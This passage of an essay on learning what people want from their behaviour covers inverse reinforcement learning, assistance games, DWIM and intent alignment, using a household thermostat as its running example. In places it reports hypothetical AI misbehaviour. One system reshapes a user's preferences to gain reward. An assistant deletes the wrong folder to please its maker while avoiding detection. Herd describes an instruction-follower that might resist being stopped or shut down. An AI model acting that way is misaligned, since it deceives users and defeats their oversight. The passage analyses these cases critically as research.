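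Later work has applied the same formula to other subjects. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a one-step version to a language model's actions, which raises the question of whether the resulting "values" belong to the model in any real sense.

### Corrections, comparisons and the off switch

People who use a machine also correct it, answer its questions and sometimes switch it off. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as *reward-rational choices*. To interpret such a choice, the system needs to know which options the person had and what each would have led to. It can then apply the noisy-rational formula as before.

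On the night of the baby's fever, the parent turned the heating back up to 20 °C instead of leaving it at 17 °C. Suppose the thermostat can tell that someone is sitting up, and compares two reward functions: the earlier one, which weighs the bill against sitting up in the cold, and one that counts only the bill. If only the bill matters, turning the heating up loses 2 points and has a probability of 0.12. Under the earlier function, it gains 8 points and is almost certain. If the two functions start out equally likely, this one correction raises the probability of the earlier function to 0.89. The thermostat learns the likely reason for the adjustment, so it can turn the heating down again once everyone is back in bed instead of adding the adjustment to a schedule.

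Switching a machine off is also evidence of a preference. If the father switches the heating off at 05:00, just as it starts to warm the house for the morning, he has chosen a cool house at 06:00 over a warm one. A machine that treats this only as a command will stop, but may start heating again at the same time tomorrow. If it treats the switch-off as a choice, it can infer that warming the house for the morning had a low reward.

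Comparisons are simpler because the system shows the person both options. Companies rely heavily on comparisons to adapt chatbots to what people want, using a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* that trains on people's choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes learning to predict such choices as the main approach to aligning leading AI systems.

If each piece of evidence depends only on the reward function, the system can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also estimate which kind of evidence would be most useful by calculating the expected information gain from each. For the two hypotheses about the dial, the thermostat's expected gain is zero from an ordinary night and about 0.30 bits from a free one (one bit would settle a fifty-fifty question). In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best evidence early on, when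 the system had little information, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

The weak point is the list of options, which the system usually has to guess. If the thermostat's ring is stuck and the family cannot turn the heating up, leaving it at 17 °C shows nothing about their preferences, but a system that models them as having a choice will count it as evidence of what they prefer. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, a system may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Most methods also assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and studies people who are still finding out what they like, as a family might be in its first winter in a new house.

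### Using a language model to list the possibilities

In all these examples, a researcher wrote down the possible wants and the available actions by hand. Language models can now do part of this work. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of two people sharing a burrito at a food truck. What we infer about them depends on what else we think they could have done, so the paper's system uses one language-model component to propose alternative actions and another to evaluate them.

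A language model can also propose what someone might prefer. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), it generates these hypotheses, works out which actions would be likely under each, and updates the hypotheses based on what the person did. The paper checks six model configurations against an exact Bayesian calculation. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses the language model only to estimate the probability of each action given a goal and a belief, then uses ordinary Bayesian arithmetic for the remaining inference. This seems safer, since a language model is likely to be better at estimating what people tend to do than at multiplying many probabilities.

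*From Weights to Words* tested a related combination of words and numbers on people. Its method learns a person's preferences from their choices as a set of weights, each on a dimension with a plain-language label, so people can read what the system has inferred about them and correct it in words. In two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films, the labelled dimensions predicted choices significantly better than randomly chosen ones. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, so this shows that the labelled ones capture something real, but not that they are the best available. Feedback in words sometimes improved the predictions further, and it consistently made people more willing to endorse the result. That willingness would help an assistant that shows its inferences, but people can also endorse a flattering description that predicts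 their choices badly.

### Working for a reward the machine cannot see

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system that has inferred a person's reward function should not simply adopt it as its own. A robot that watches someone every morning can infer that the person wants coffee. It should then want the person to get coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

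One proposal is the *assistance game*, which has two players, a person and a machine. Both receive the same reward, which is determined by the person's reward function. The person knows this function, but the machine has only a probability for each possible function. The machine's aim never changes, but it gets better at achieving that aim as it learns more about the person.

This gives the machine a reason to find out what the person wants. Suppose the thermostat must choose the temperature on the free night before it has observed the family. Turning the heating down is worth 2 points if they like to sleep cool and −1 if they only wanted a lower bill, so at even odds it is worth 0.5 on average. Leaving the heating on is worth 0. If the thermostat knew which hypothesis was true, it could turn the heating down only if they like to sleep cool, and earn 1 point on average. The information is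 therefore worth half a point, and watching or asking is worthwhile if the burden on the family is smaller than that. Nobody has to program the machine separately to seek information. A thermostat rewarded only for keeping to its schedule would gain nothing by asking.

The person also has a reason to teach the robot what she prefers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and then a robot make office supplies. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 of either or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. If only her own output counted, she would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own output is worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.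 Making one of each is her best choice whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55.

An ordinary IRL system assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, so it cannot account for this kind of teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of teaching on a simulated robot in a grid world, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions in each condition. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from those that simply earned the highest reward. It also did best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, and when it assumed perfect behaviour it could not distinguish between the many reward functions that led to the same best path.

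Assistance games are hard to compute because the machine has to plan over everything it might come to believe about the person. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which tries to scale them up, notes that earlier work used small grid worlds and at most about ten possible values for the reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes full planning as too slow to do while the machine is running, but gives an exact solution for problems in which one step is enough to resolve the machine's uncertainty.

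*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead lets both players learn over many rounds. It proves that their average shortfall from about 63% of the best possible result shrinks towards zero. Without prior coordination, the bound on the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power of 3/4. If we ignore constants and logarithms, and count one round per night, a family would need 10,000 nights, or about 27 years, to bring the average shortfall down to a tenth. A second version needs only about 100 nights, but the family and the thermostat must first agree on a code that links sequences of actions to ways of running the heating. Both versions also require the family to follow a learning algorithm.

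## What can behaviour not reveal about what a person wants?

Different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, so a thermostat could not narrow them down to one, even with the right rule for linking wants to actions and a lifetime of records. The function that gives every outcome zero is an extreme case, but there are many others.

One way to build them is *potential shaping*. Give each situation a number, called its potential. Anyone who enters a situation receives its potential, and anyone who leaves it pays the potential back:

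$$R_2 = R_1 + \gamma\,\Phi(\text{new situation}) - \Phi(\text{old situation})$$

R₁ is the original reward function, Φ is the potential, and γ is the *discount rate*, the value today of a point that arrives one night later. Suppose a family's reward function gives 2 points for each night at 17 °C and none for a night at 20 °C. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, and that the potential is 5 for a cool house and 0 for a warm one.

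| From one night to the next, the house | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| goes from warm to cool | 2 | 6.5 |
| stays cool | 2 | 1.5 |
| goes from cool to warm | 0 | −5 |
| stays warm | 0 | 0 |

Under the shaped function, the family loves turning the heating down, hates turning it up, and gets only mild pleasure from a house that stays cool. But the potentials cancel over time. If the house starts out cool, every plan's discounted total is 5 points lower than under the original function. If it starts out warm, the totals are the same. The gaps between plans therefore don't change, and even a noisy chooser behaves identically under both functions. Any other potential would work as well as 5, so infinitely many reward functions fit the family's behaviour.

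*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions various kinds of evidence leave open, even with unlimited data. Watching a noisy-rational person in one environment can't rule out potential shaping or one other change, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a family's old boiler starts nine times out of ten. Turning it on might be worth 10 points when it starts and 0 when it fails, or 8 when it starts and 18 when it fails. Both average 9, so the family would behave the same way, although in the second case they would prefer the boiler to fail.

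This ambiguity does no harm if the thermostat only has to run the same boiler in the same house, because all these functions agree on the best action. It matters when something changes, such as the boiler ageing until it starts only half the time. Turning it on is then worth 5 points under the first function and 13 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment responds differently from the old one, the evidence can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained. Their proof allows rewards that depend on an action's outcome, including rewards for breakdowns. A designer who rules out such implausible rewards in advance will face less ambiguity.

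A system can also learn more by watching the same person in different environments, as Cao and colleagues found, or by asking people to compare short stretches of behaviour. In theory, if people's errors follow the noisy-rational formula, enough comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen. Perfect answers would reveal less, because they would show which option a person prefers but not how strongly.

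### The family that always chooses the worst

Observing a person in more environments doesn't help if the system has no information about how rational the person is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's good sense, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour that the reward function and planner produce together.

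Suppose a thermostat could predict exactly what a family would do in every situation. The family turns the heating down at 22:00, perhaps because they like a cool house and are good at getting what they like. But a family that hated a cool house and always chose the worst option by its own standards would do the same. A perfect maximiser of a reward function R and a perfect minimiser of −R make identical choices in every situation, so no experiment, such as making the heating free, could distinguish them. A third family might turn the dial the same way without caring about anything. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if we assume nothing about how people turn what they want into choices.

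Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any planner and reward function that reproduce someone's behaviour are enough to work out that behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One combines a reward function of zero with a planner that outputs the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Another combines a reward function that gives a point for whatever the person does with a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward.

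A sensible pair probably needs more information, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment on *anchoring*, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the buyers would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex. In support, they point out that people disagree about what is rational and have long failed to find a formula for it. However, their argument doesn't depend entirely on this conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program, so even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its opposite would be about as simple.

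People nevertheless judge each other's wants fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Designers can draw on psychology to build similar assumptions into a machine. People forget, give in to temptation and misjudge risks, but they don't consistently pursue the opposite of what they want. That assumption alone rules out the family that always chooses what it wants least, so the result is a weak reason to doubt that a family likes cool nights. Cases where a mistake and a preference look alike are more troubling. If the father leaves the heating on while everyone is away for the weekend, he may have forgotten it, or he may be worried about frozen pipes.

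Evidence about how a person reached a decision could also help. In an example from the same paper, a poker player has a very strong hand, which her opponent can beat only if he holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her call fits both explanations, although their reward functions for this hand are exact opposites. If we could see that she called because she had calculated from the cards that she would probably win, we would know that she wanted the money. But we would have to know what each part of her calculation represented, which is difficult with a brain.

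It would be easier for a thermostat's designer to ask a user what she wants than to infer it from how she uses the thermostat. Her answer is still behaviour, so the designer would have to assume that she usually means what she says, but most people make that assumption every day and the designer could reasonably make it too.

### Reading a tempted person as a rational one

A system that assumes people roughly pursue what they want also needs to know what kinds of mistakes they make. The noisy-rational model treats mistakes as random, but many follow a pattern. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking accurately and still be wrong about what they value.

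Their main example is about lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and she ends up in the doughnut shop. Beth has similar preferences, but she takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. The researchers explain both with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward that is d steps away counts for

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, since $110 tomorrow counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the same person prefers to wait when both payments are far off. Similarly, Alice prefers the café when she sets out and the doughnuts when she can nearly reach them. Beth foresees this and keeps away.

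Evans and colleagues gave their program data on three lunches by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A model that leaves out temptation infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The researchers' model can explain the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation, and it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. This shows only that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's, and both could be wrong about the diner.

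Ignorance can produce the same behaviour as temptation. Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed, and Alice might not have known about another doughnut shop nearer to where she started. Participants who had no information about the walkers' earlier lunches or what the walkers knew favoured mistaken beliefs and simple preferences over temptation as explanations. Another group, who had seen two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the café and knew that the walker was well informed, rated temptation highest. A few actions are therefore often not enough to separate what people want from what they believe and what tempts them.

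A system that knows about a bias can allow for it. *Human irrationality* (2021) makes this point with simulated people who had various biases. It found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage than the differences between the biases, and that some irrationality even made inference easier. In one case, the simulated person could look only four steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward without noticing one further away. A system that assumed noisy rationality would conclude that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one.

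### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

No model of a person will ever be exact, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first shows that they may not when actions can vary continuously, like the position of a dial. For any record of such actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. This person would have to be very odd, matching the model everywhere except at the precise actions in the record, which they would strongly favour if they had one particular set of wants. In the paper's example, the model underestimates how likely the person is to take actions in a tiny range by a factor of a billion.

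The good news is that the error stays bounded when behaviour depends on the reward in a well-behaved way, a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as the reward changes must not become attractive again as the reward changes further in the same direction. If you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, for example, a higher reward for chocolate should never make you choose vanilla. Under this condition,

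$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \leq \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the human model}$$

where c is larger when the data narrow down the reward more sharply. Halving the model's error halves the bound. The condition does not always hold, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then changed the system's model of the player in stages, from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The system's estimate of where the player was trying to land improved as the model did, and small errors in the model never led to large errors in the estimate. This is encouraging,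 but the system had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and a household's wants are harder to summarise.

Skalse and Abate are less optimistic in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They show that a system that assumes perfect behaviour can misjudge what a person wants if that assumption is even slightly wrong. A system that assumes noisy rationality still identifies the best actions if the person takes them more often than the others, and it ranks all policies correctly even if it has the wrong value for the noise parameter β. However, neither system is guaranteed to identify even the best actions if it assumes the wrong discount rate or is wrong about how actions affect the world.

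Skalse and Abate measured how wrong the result could be in a follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Their scale runs from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated functions score about 0.5. They proved that a score below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed if the discount rate is wrong, however small the error.

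The reason is potential shaping. Suppose the family's true discount rate is 0.90 and the thermostat uses 0.91. The thermostat cannot distinguish "2 points per cool night" from the same function shaped with a potential of −1,000 for a cool house, because the potentials cancel at 0.91. At 0.90, a hundredth of the potential, −10 points, remains for every cool night, so the shaped function gives each cool night 2 − 10 = −8 points and makes a warm house the better choice.

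No sensible designer would accept this function, which takes away 908 points for turning the heating down and awards 1,000 for turning it up. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analysed the worst case, and that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of the problem. Hong and colleagues avoid it by assuming that only one reward function fits the data. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions, since two functions with tiny values can be very close and still rank everything in opposite orders. The two groups' results are compatible, because small errors in the model stay small if the designer has already excluded the strange reward functions, but may grow otherwise.

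### Behaviour that people regret

Suppose the father decides in October to keep the house at 17 °C in the evenings and spend the savings on a holiday. Most evenings he sits down, feels cold and turns the heating up to 21 °C, and when the bill arrives he regrets it. A thermostat with a perfect model of him could predict every adjustment, but those predictions wouldn't determine whether it should follow his October plan or his evening adjustments.

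*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models an online platform that tries to benefit its users but observes only their engagement, such as how long they keep watching. The users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment can differ from what they want.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a woman decides each evening whether to open a video app, and once it is open she watches for as long as the next video tempts her. At first she watches for 20 minutes, and the evening is worth 3 points more to her than if she had read a book. The company then makes each video start automatically. She now watches for 40 minutes, but the advantage over the book drops to 1 point. When the company adds cliffhangers, she watches for an hour, wishes she had read the book, and after a week deletes the app. If the company measured only her viewing time, it would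 have thought each change was an improvement until she deleted the app.

Both patterns occur in the paper's model. Long sessions can do users little good, and changes can steadily increase engagement until users suddenly quit. But the company can't solve the problem by aiming for less engagement, because better videos might make the woman watch for longer and be happier about it. Whether more engagement is good for users depends on how the content has changed, which the company can't tell from viewing time alone.

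Ranking by engagement can change what people see considerably. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based timeline with a chronological one, looking at the first ten tweets in each. These are some of the accounts that gained or lost the most appearances:

| Account | Appearances in the engagement timeline minus appearances in the chronological one |
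|---|---|
| Elon Musk | +1,236 |
| Ron Filipkowski | +144 |
| @EndWokeness | +58 |
| @CalltoActivism | +53 |
| Associated Press | −214 |
| CNN | −246 |
| New York Times | −394 |
| Reuters | −518 |

Musk, who owned the company, gained more than eight times as many appearances as the next account, so we can infer little about the others from his figure. Several of the other accounts that gained were political, while many of those that lost were news organisations. Part of the difference may be that news organisations post often, which gives them many places in a chronological timeline. Counts like these also can't show which timeline people would rather have read, so researchers have to ask them.

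People's behaviour does give some evidence of what they endorse. Beth's detour suggests that she would rather not eat doughnuts, and if the father asked his wife to set a PIN on the thermostat, that would be good reason to give his October plan more weight. A system can look for actions like these, in which people restrict their own later choices. But people can also make resolutions that are too strict, so a system should not always favour the plan over what the person wants when he is sitting in the cold.

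### When the system changes what people want

A system can also change the preferences it measures. If a thermostat keeps the house at 19 °C all winter, the family may get used to 19 °C and stop touching the dial. From the record, it would look as if the thermostat had found the temperature they already preferred, although it had partly created that preference.

A system can also have a reason to do this. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that serves a person's reward function and can change the person's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can earn 10 points by serving the person's current wants. It could instead make the person act as if they wanted something that is easy to supply. The system assigns a 10% probability to this new want being genuine, in which case satisfying it is worth 60 points. Otherwise, the result is worth 5. Changing the person therefore earns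 an average of 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5 points, slightly more than serving their current wants. Their everyday example is a system that shows people a manipulative advertisement and, when they buy the product, infers that they really like it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to predict such changes before a company releases a recommender system. The method learns how preferences respond to recommendations, then compares the predicted preferences with reference points it treats as safe, such as the user's initial preferences or those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. In simulations, systems penalized for moving users' preferences away from these points kept those preferences significantly closer to them. Researchers can check whether the method predicts real people's behaviour, but they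 have no independent record of those people's preferences to compare with its estimates. The reference points are also debatable, since someone who has learned to enjoy jazz from a recommender may be glad of the change.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that this problem affects any system whose only aim is to satisfy the preferences people express. A system can achieve that aim by respecting people's choices, but also by shaping what they want so that they agree. The paper also describes layers of preferences, some more abstract or longer-lasting than others, so a designer has to decide which layer should take priority.

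### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that a machine should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. People construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a system can use preferences as evidence of those things and as a proxy for them. On this view, inferring a family's preferences from the thermostat dial is still useful, because those preferences are evidence of what the family cares about.

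The paper proposes several replacements for preferences. Designers would no longer assume that a rational person maximises expected reward, and would look for ways for systems to reason about whether a preference is a good one to have. Systems would also learn to distinguish what a person judges to be good of its kind from what they prefer all things considered. For example, the parents may think 17 °C is a good temperature for sleeping but still want 20 °C tonight because the baby is ill.

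A system would have a social role with its own scope and standards, instead of trying to match preferences. A thermostat's role might include keeping the house safe and heating costs within the family's budget, but not persuading anyone to like the cold. Where people disagree, the paper favours a pluralistic and *contractualist* approach, which looks for terms that the people affected could agree to instead of adding up their preferences. If one parent wants 17 °C and the other 21 °C, the average of 19 °C may suit neither. They might agree more easily on a cool bedroom and a warm study.

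This is a convincing objection to treating the dial as the final authority, but it makes the thermostat's task harder. The system would have to infer preferences from behaviour and then values from preferences, and it could make mistakes at both steps. The paper accepts that this means giving up a precise mathematical target. Somebody also has to define the role, and a company that sells both thermostats and gas might define it differently from the family that pays the bill.

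## What does it mean for a machine to do what I mean?

People also tell machines what they want, by typing or speaking, so a machine doesn't have to infer everything from their behaviour. But people mistype, leave things out and say things they don't quite mean. Warren Teitelman's *Automated programmering* (1972) describes a system for writing Lisp programs with a feature called DWIM, short for "do what I mean", which was meant to allow for this.

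### Guessing what the programmer typed

DWIM ran when a Lisp expression failed because it contained a name that had no value (an *unbound atom*) or called a function that didn't exist. Suppose a user has written a factorial function named FACT and types FATC by mistake. DWIM compares FATC with a list of names, finds that FACT is very close, prints the correction and runs FACT.

Teitelman's system added the functions and variables in each of the user's requests to spelling lists, which were typically 20 to 50 words long. It moved words that the user often misspelled to the front and skipped words that were obviously too long or too short, so on average it considered only about five. It also allowed for common slips, such as swapped letters, or an 8 where the user had meant to hold down shift and type an opening parenthesis. Users could also give it information about their typing. Fast typists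 swap letters more often than people who hunt for each key, so DWIM was less likely to treat an error as a swap when the user was slow.

DWIM also used context. If the definition of FACT contained the unknown name NN, and the function's argument was N, DWIM guessed that NN meant N. Because this changed the user's program, it showed the correction and waited. The user could type Y to accept it or N to refuse, and after a refusal the program stopped with an error, as it would have without DWIM. If the user did nothing for a set time, DWIM made the correction. The Interlisp manual's chapter *DWIM*, which documents a later version, adds that a user who wanted more time to think could press the space bar to make it wait indefinitely. It also describes a "trusting" mode that made most corrections without asking.

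Teitelman argued that a wrong guess did little harm. The program had already failed, so the user would have had to step in anyway, and could undo the correction. A footnote in the Interlisp manual describes one possible exception, in which a mistaken correction starts something destructive and the user can't interrupt it in time, but reports that this had not yet happened.

According to its manual, DWIM handled errors that another Lisp programmer could correct without knowing the program's purpose, so it did not need to represent that purpose. A programmer can see that FATC should be FACT without knowing why the user wants a factorial. If the user had asked for the factorial of 3 when she needed the factorial of 4, nothing would have failed, so DWIM would not have started. Teitelman presented the system as a first step and hoped that later versions would represent the intent behind a request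 so that users could be less specific.

### Deleting everything, helpfully

The entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, tells what happened when Teitelman added a similar feature to the command interpreter at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, though the anecdote may be embellished. The text editor there marked backup files by adding a $ to the end of their names. To free some disk space, a colleague typed "delete *$" to delete all files with that ending. DWIM reported that it had found none and assumed he meant "delete *", then started deleting every file on the disk. He stopped it after it had deleted about half a dozen.

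The colleague had made no mistake. His command matched no files, so the software should have done nothing, but it treated the empty result as a typing error. It then chose the correction closest in spelling, a command that differed by one character but removed everything instead of just the leftovers. Teitelman's argument that a wrong guess does little harm didn't apply, because it assumes that the user would have had to step in anyway.

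Inverse planning would have given a better answer. Suppose people want to delete their backups ten times as often as they want to delete everything. Suppose also that someone who wants to delete everything adds a stray $ once in 500 attempts, while someone who wants to delete only the backups nearly always types the command correctly. With these invented numbers, the odds are about 5,000 to 1 that the colleague wanted to delete only the backups.

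The Jargon File also says that DWIM suited Teitelman's own typing errors and often miscorrected other people's. Some users said the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine".

### "Clear out my old files"

Suppose the mother in the thermostat household sees a warning that her laptop is nearly full. She wants to save a long video of her older child's class trip, so she tells an AI assistant, "Clear out my old files." Her request contains no typos, but "what I mean" could still refer to several things.

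Her literal words cover every old file she owns, including her tax records and the baby's scans. They don't determine how old a file has to be, or whether to delete it or move it. If the context doesn't either, the instruction is underspecified.

She meant to convey something narrower. The philosopher Paul Grice explained a speaker's meaning in terms of the intentions she wants her hearer to recognise. He also pointed out that hearers assume a speaker is being cooperative and will mention whatever they need to know. Deleting tax records would be unusual, so she would have said so if she wanted that. She has just seen a storage warning, so she probably means old downloads and duplicates.

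She wants to make room for the video. If the old downloads take up 2 gigabytes and the video needs 10, the assistant could make more room by deleting a film she bought last week. But she gave permission only to delete old files. Her purpose can help the assistant work out which old files she meant, but it doesn't justify deleting new ones.

What she would want if she were better informed can differ from all of these. For example, an old folder named "copies" might hold the only surviving version of some family photos because a backup failed. She may mean to delete the folder, but would change her mind if she knew. The assistant could tell her about the failed backup and let her decide.

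What is good for her may differ again. She might want to delete letters from a former friend, knowing what they are, while the assistant predicts that she'll regret it in ten years. If the assistant quietly kept them, it might be acting in her interest, but it would not be doing what she meant.

When "do what I mean" refers to user intent, it covers what the user meant to convey and, within the limits of her request, her purpose. If the machine knows something she doesn't, that is a reason to tell her. Acting on that knowledge without telling her, or overruling her for her own good, needs a separate justification.

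### Six levels of meaning it

*Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, orders similar distinctions by how much a very capable AI would need to understand about its user. Its examples are about curing cancer, but the table applies its levels to a thermostat whose owners tell it to cut the heating bill.

| Level | What the thermostat might do |
|---|---|
| No understanding of human intentions | Propose turning the boiler off until spring, and leave it to the family to spot the problem |
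| Do what you don't know I dislike | Propose a plan that avoids freezing the baby or the pipes, because it has a general idea of what people care about |
| Do what you know I understood | Point out that the parents don't seem to expect the plan to leave the study at 14 °C |
| Do what I know I mean | Use a model of the parents' psychology to work out that they want to save for a holiday without being miserable at home |
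| Do what I don't know I mean | Notice that the parents would change their minds if they knew about a cheaper tariff, and tell them |
| Extrapolated volition | Do what the parents would have told it to do if they were as intelligent as the system |

The level named "do what you know I understood" seems especially useful for how little it requires. The thermostat only has to compare what the family expects to happen with what it predicts will happen, without working out what would make them happy. In the file-deletion story, a system that made this comparison would have found that the user expected to lose a few backups but was about to lose everything.

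Higher levels also have drawbacks. Arbital warns that a system that uses a complicated model of people to make its own plans will be harder to train and more likely to break. Using the model only to flag problems in plans made some other way may be safer. A detailed psychological model of the user would also make it easier for the system to deceive her if something else went wrong.

Another danger is complacency, because an assistant can feel perfectly reliable long before it is safe to leave unchecked. If it guesses correctly 99% of the time, its owner may stop checking. At one request a day, it would still be wrong three or four times a year, and one of those errors could affect the family photos. Arbital contrasts this with an accuracy of 99.999999%, or one error in about 270,000 years of daily requests.

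### Trying, and checking

Paul Christiano defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. An AI can meet this definition and still misunderstand what the person wants. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) lists this among the simplest definitions to have gained acceptance. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the more specific name *intent alignment*.

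On this definition, an assistant that deletes the wrong folder because it misunderstood the mother is still aligned with her. It needs better information, or should have asked. An assistant that knows which folder she means but deletes another to get a higher score from its maker is not aligned, even if she never notices. The two problems need different remedies, because more knowledge about the mother would help the first assistant but might only make the second better at avoiding detection.

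One objection is that the definition depends on two unclear words, "wants" and "trying". "Wants" could refer to any of the things the user might have meant by her request. "Trying" is also unclear when applied to software, because a system may not be trying to do what its developers trained it to do. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people aren't trying to do that at any given moment.

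The definition also leaves out some serious failures. An assistant could try to help the mother and still change her values, for example with persuasive but wrong arguments. Calling this a failure of competence rather than alignment may make it sound less urgent, although the result could be just as bad for her. This is a good reason not to treat intent alignment as the whole of safety, but the distinction between trying and succeeding is still useful.

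Seth Herd has proposed a more specific aim, to "do what I mean and check". The assistant works out what the user probably meant, predicts what would happen if it did that, and confirms anything important before acting. It might tell the mother that it is about to delete 212 old downloads and leave her documents alone. It tries to follow her instructions as she intended them, without trying to satisfy all her deeper wishes. If the assistant infers that she needs a rest, it may suggest one, but it shouldn't cancel her appointments.

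Herd raises several objections to his own approach in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). If a system's strongest goal is to complete its latest instruction, it has a reason to avoid receiving a new one. Suppose the mother says "stop" halfway through the deletion. Stopping would leave the instruction unfinished, so a sufficiently capable system might try to prevent her from saying it. Herd suggests giving openness to the next instruction priority over completing the current one. But then the system has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't follow any instructions after that. He therefore ranks shutting down on request first, openness to new instructions second, and the current instruction third. He admits this feels like a clumsy hack, though he thinks developers might well try it.

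Somebody also has to decide whose instructions count. The father may say "keep everything" an hour after the mother says "clear it out", and a stranger may imitate either of them. People have repeatedly found wordings, known as *jailbreaks*, that trick language models into ignoring their restrictions, and Herd worries that training a system to be more obedient would make it obey more of these too. Even without tricks, people can ask for foolish or malicious things, and a machine that understands exactly what they mean will be better at carrying them out.

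A deeper objection is that following instructions properly already requires sharing the user's values. To know which old files matter, the assistant has to know what the mother cares about, so the approach may not avoid the difficulty of learning her values. This objection seems only partly right. The assistant does need to know that people value family photos, but it doesn't need a complete account of what makes her life go well, and it can check with her about some of what it doesn't know.

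Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that if a machine pursued long-term goals of its own as hard as it could, even a small flaw in those goals could be a serious problem. He thinks the aim should be machines that follow instructions safely, which leaves much more room for error. Herd now thinks this approach is harder than he first thought, but still easier than giving a machine human values directly, and more likely to be what developers try.

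### The instruction as evidence

Checking works only if the machine can tell when its instructions might not fit the situation. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives it a way to do this. The machine treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what she wants, rather than as a definition of it.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She has never thought about lava, because there was none in the places she had in mind, so her reward function includes no penalty for crossing it. If the robot later comes to a field of lava and takes the reward function literally, it drives across whenever that is the shortest route.

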